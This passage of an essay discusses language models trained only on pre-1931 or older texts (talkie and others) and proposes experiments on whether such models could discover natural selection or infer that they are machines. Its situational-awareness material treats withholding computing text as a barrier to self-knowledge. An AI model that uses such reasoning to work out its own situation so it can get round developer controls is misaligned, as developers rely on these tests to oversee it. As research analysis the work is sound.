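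To work out what it is, a system needs both clues about itself and some idea of what they might indicate. The models that had not read about Pangolin saw the same German answers but could not name it. Treutlein's models identified Paris, a city they already knew from earlier training. The closest they came to learning something new was with arithmetic functions such as "add 883", which they had probably rarely seen before but could build from ordinary addition.

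In these experiments, models chose an explanation or assembled one from familiar parts. Darwin and Wallace also had to realize that the effects of selection accumulate. The human delay becomes relevant again for a system that has to take a similar step, but a system trained on biology books would not have to. Developers who wanted to put a system closer to Aristotle's position would have to remove much more than text about AI from its training data, or train it only on text from before anyone had built a computer.

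## Language models trained only on old texts as a test

Several groups have trained language models from scratch only on old texts. Owain Evans, one of the makers of the Situational Awareness Dataset, calls these vintage language models and argued for building them in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. The training texts might end at 2019, 1900 or even AD 200. Evans also proposed training a model only on texts from before 1600, which predate Newton's laws, probability theory and the theory of evolution. Researchers could see whether the model reinvented them, which Evans thought might be very difficult given what people knew at the time.

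Training language models only on old texts would be the closest thing to an experiment on humanity's late discovery of its evolutionary origins. Humanity searched for its origins only once, but researchers could repeat the search thousands of times with models and vary their training texts. Telling a current model to forget Darwin would not give the same result because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, asking a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later.

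### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computing.

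The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead came from questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from transcription errors, since software transcribed every page from a scan. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

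To test how well talkie could predict the future, the team measured the surprisal of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. A text to which the model assigns probability P has a surprisal of −log₂ P bits, which the team divided by the text's length in bytes. A 100-byte description has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at 1 bit per byte and 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times smaller, at 1.2 bits per byte. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and levelled off for later events.

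The team also tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program one. They gave talkie and other vintage models a few short Python programs as examples and allowed them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

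Talkie is a poor substitute for an intelligent person from the 1930s, who could learn Python without any problem, as Sloan (2026) remarks in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*. It is weak even on its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tested models on questions about the past. Talkie beat the others when the test only compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. But when models had to answer in their own words, its chat version scored 23 percent on knowledge, against 94 percent for Kimi K3, a current Chinese model. If talkie fails to discover something, that could simply mean that it is a weak model.

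### How talkie describes itself

The easiest thing for a vintage model to discover about itself might be that its texts stop at a certain date, but talkie apparently can't. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most* quotes Duvenaud as saying that such models are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cutoff date by introspection. Duvenaud also noted that talkie has no system prompt, the hidden opening text in which developers often tell a chatbot what it is and the current date.

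Talkie's surprise is higher for descriptions of events after 1930. Researchers who plotted this surprise by decade could roughly guess the cutoff date without being told, but talkie isn't given the plot. A more capable system with access to its own probabilities could run the same test on itself if it had descriptions of later events, which its users' questions might supply.

Talkie's answers about itself usually describe a human being. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked its chat version "Who are you?", which doesn't invite a specifically human answer, and the normal answers were historical people and professions. When Breen turned single neurons in the network up or down, the answers were stranger and included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen. In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, where the question does invite a human answer, talkie's reply describes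 an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised.

These answers are weak evidence that talkie believes it is a person, as a system might if it followed Hume's observation that reason always arises from birth. The team used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, encyclopedias and similar books to teach talkie to converse, and nobody in those books introduces himself as a machine. Before their conversation training, modern models may also fail to call themselves AIs, even when their training text discusses AI. Šekrst tracked how likely an open model was to complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have…" in the usual way during its training on general text. The probability stayed flat, even though that text contained the phrase.

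Modern models also helped train talkie for conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored talkie's answers for how well they followed instructions, and the average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team then trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and a smaller version wrote in modern-looking lists after the process. Claude may also have favoured some ways of talking about oneself over others, but nobody can tell from talkie's answers alone.

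Texts from 1930 and earlier also discuss thinking machines. Ada Lovelace speculated in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine might compose music. The novelist Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines were evolving much as Darwin said animals had, with humans doing the selecting, and Karel Čapek's play about robots reached English readers in 1923. A reasoner with these texts could at least consider that it was a machine. Talkie does not seem to apply these ideas to itself. When one user asked about digital computers, its answer described people who calculate on their fingers, because in 1930 a computer was usually a person.

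### Later facts in old books

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. Roosevelt was first elected president in 1932, so this is temporal leakage, meaning that later information had slipped into the training data. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

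Later facts can get into the training data through a modern book with the wrong date in the catalogue, or through an old book with a new introduction or footnotes. The newest transcription systems can also add them, because they are AI models and sometimes fill in a smudged page with modern facts. Even a small error rate matters in a large library. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. If one in a thousand of those was misdated and actually written later, the training data would include about 136 later documents.

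A standard check for leakage is to ask a model about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) did this with TypewriterLM and several other models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It notes that leakage can also affect correct answers about earlier events, because a model may have learned about them from a modern history. A check on famous events will also miss a single footnote comparing Lucretius with Darwin, and that footnote could spoil a test of whether a model can produce the idea of natural selection.

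Evans points out a subtler kind of leakage. Later events partly determine which old texts people keep and copy, so there is always a "shadow of the future" on the past. Hutton's chapter and Matthew's book on timber are easier to find today than they were in 1850 because historians searched for Darwin's predecessors. A model trained on today's digital libraries would probably see a more helpful selection of old texts than any naturalist of the time did.

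Talkie's leaks also show that a model can contain a fact without drawing the obvious conclusion from it. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. In another user's test, it predicted such a war for 1936. A weak restricted system might likewise fail to connect scattered facts about AI, but a strong one might put them together.

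### Handing a model the evidence

Talkie's makers repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla tried a version of this test with Machina Mirabilis, a 3.3-billion-parameter model about a quarter of talkie's size. Hla trained it on text from before 1900, then prompted it with the evidence behind relativity and quantum theory.

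The prompts are necessary because some of the evidence is newer than the training text. For example, Philipp Lenard showed in 1902 that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not give each electron more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light comes in separate packets. A model whose training text ends in 1900 can use Lenard's result only if a prompt includes it.

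But choosing the evidence is part of the discovery. Suppose a physicist in 1900 knew 1,000 puzzling observations, and five of them together pointed to a new theory. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five observations from 1,000. Someone who lists the right five in a prompt has already made that choice, and has also revealed that there is something to explain. A correct answer would show that a model can take the last step, which is less than Einstein did and much less than a system would have to do without a prompt.

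Grading is also a problem, because anyone who knows quantum theory can find a hint of it in a vague sentence about light and energy, just as Osborn found natural selection among the early Greeks. A fair test would need to define in advance what qualifies as the discovery and count the wrong theories the model produced along the way.

### Too little text from before Darwin

None of these models can show how hard it is to discover natural selection, because their texts all run past 1858.

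| Model | Texts stop in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 136,302 documents |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1899 | 3.3 billion parameters |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | about 7 billion parameters |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 1917 | 3.1 billion words of text |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion parameters |

Talkie's training cutoff is late enough to include Fisher's 1930 book on the mathematics of natural selection. Talkie therefore can't test whether a model could discover the origin of species independently, though it can help test whether a model can infer that it is a machine.

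A model trained on earlier texts would be much weaker because so little text survives. A common rule of thumb is that efficient training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, which is talkie's ratio. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses the rule to show that a million words of historical Polish would support a model of only about 100,000 parameters. Eighteenth Century Collections Online, a large archive of British printing, has about 33 million pages. At 300 words a page, that is about 10 billion words, enough at the same ratio of words to parameters for a model of about a billion parameters, a thirteenth of talkie's size. Very little of the text would concern nature. Even in TimeCapsule's collection, only 1.56 percent of the documents are about science and natural philosophy.

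Developers can work around the rule by repeating texts or using a larger model than it recommends. Evans suggests training a weak model on genuine old texts, then using paraphrases it writes to help train a stronger one. This would give the stronger model more practice with the language but no new observations. Old texts also lack practical knowledge that people never wrote down. Evans makes this point about engineering, but much of what a cattle breeder knew in 1750 must be missing too.

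A stronger model trained on text through 1930 is much more feasible. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release an intermediate model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

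### A strong model that stops in 1812

Two experiments would test the comparison much more directly. The first would measure how hard it is to discover natural selection, using a capable model trained only on text from before 1813, when Wells presented his paper on skin colour. The researchers would also have to remove Hutton's chapter of 1794. They could leave in Malthus's essay, Cuvier's work on extinct animals, Lamarck's theory and everything on breeding, so the model would have roughly what Wells had.

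They could then give the model increasing amounts of help and record how much it needed:

| Help given | What success would favour |
|---|---|
| None, only time and freedom to choose its own questions | The expectation that a restricted system will discover its origins |
| The question of how species arise | Ignorance lasts only until something raises the question |
| The question, plus the facts that animals have too many young, vary and pass on their differences | The missing step was choosing the right facts |
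| All this, plus a hint that nature might select as breeders do | The idea is hard to find even with the evidence in hand |

Failure even with the last hint would give the strongest support for expecting a capable reasoner to stay ignorant of its origins. An answer should count as a success only if it says that the effects of selection accumulate and can produce new species, since Hutton, Blyth and Jenkin all understood selection without accepting this. The answers should be mixed with real passages from Lamarck, Wells and others, and judges should grade them all without knowing who wrote them. If the judges credit Lamarck with natural selection, their standard is too loose.

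Repeating the experiment with cutoffs in 1600 and 1750 would test the explanations of the human delay. If all three models found natural selection as soon as someone asked how species arise, people before 1800 had enough evidence and mostly lacked the question. If only the model with the 1812 cutoff succeeded, the new fossils and specimens probably mattered more. If none did, a capable reasoner can have most of what Wells had and still miss the idea.

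Repeating the test would also solve the problem of having only one case. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, humanity's single wait gives an interval for the average wait whose upper end is 146 times its lower end. Twenty independent discoveries would reduce that ratio to about 2.4. The discoveries would have to come from separately trained models, not from copies of one model.

A long series of failures would not show that a model cannot make the discovery. If a model fails in 1,000 independent runs, its chance of success per run could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A developer who ran 10,000 copies could then expect up to 30 of them to make the discovery.

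### A strong model without any text on computing

The other experiment would test whether a model can work out that it is a machine. The researchers could start from the trillion tokens that Levine and colleagues expect to collect, and remove Babbage, Butler, Čapek and anything else about machines that calculate or think. Old print is a better starting point than filtered web pages, which are full of links, passwords and other signs of computers. But even texts from before 1813 could give the model hints or mislead it. Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of calculation in 1651. The Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess, had a person hidden inside, so a model that read about it might guess that it was a person in a box.

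Conversation training would need as much care as the choice of old texts. Current chatbots must not score the answers, and the examples should not teach the model to speak as a man or as a machine. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges. A twin model trained on modern text should get exactly the same conversation training. If neither model works out that it is an AI, the vintage model's failure would not show that its lack of texts on computing was the cause.

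The researchers would then give the model evidence about itself a little at a time, for example, that it can answer a forty-page letter in seconds, has no memory of yesterday, and cannot describe the room it is in. In a parallel version, they would present the same facts as a description of an unknown correspondent and ask the model what the correspondent is.

A model that recognised neither the correspondent nor itself as a machine would lack the concept, which would support the reassuring lesson. If it recognised the correspondent but not itself, it would be like Perry before he noticed his own torn sack, and the barrier Byrnes hoped for would be working for the moment. If it recognised both, withholding text about computers would not have been enough.

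The researchers could also test the model's behavior, as the Situational Awareness Dataset does, by giving it a page with one instruction for readers who have a body and another for readers who do not. They should check separately whether the model has any idea of training, since it might guess only that somebody built it.

How the results changed with model size would matter as much as any single result. Talkie models improved slowly at programming as they grew, and their ability to recognise what they are might improve in the same way. If that recognition appeared only in the largest models, a developer could not rely on tests of a small system to predict what a larger one would work out. If it did not appear at any size, even after years of clues from users' questions, the human delay would seem a much better guide to what to expect from AI systems.
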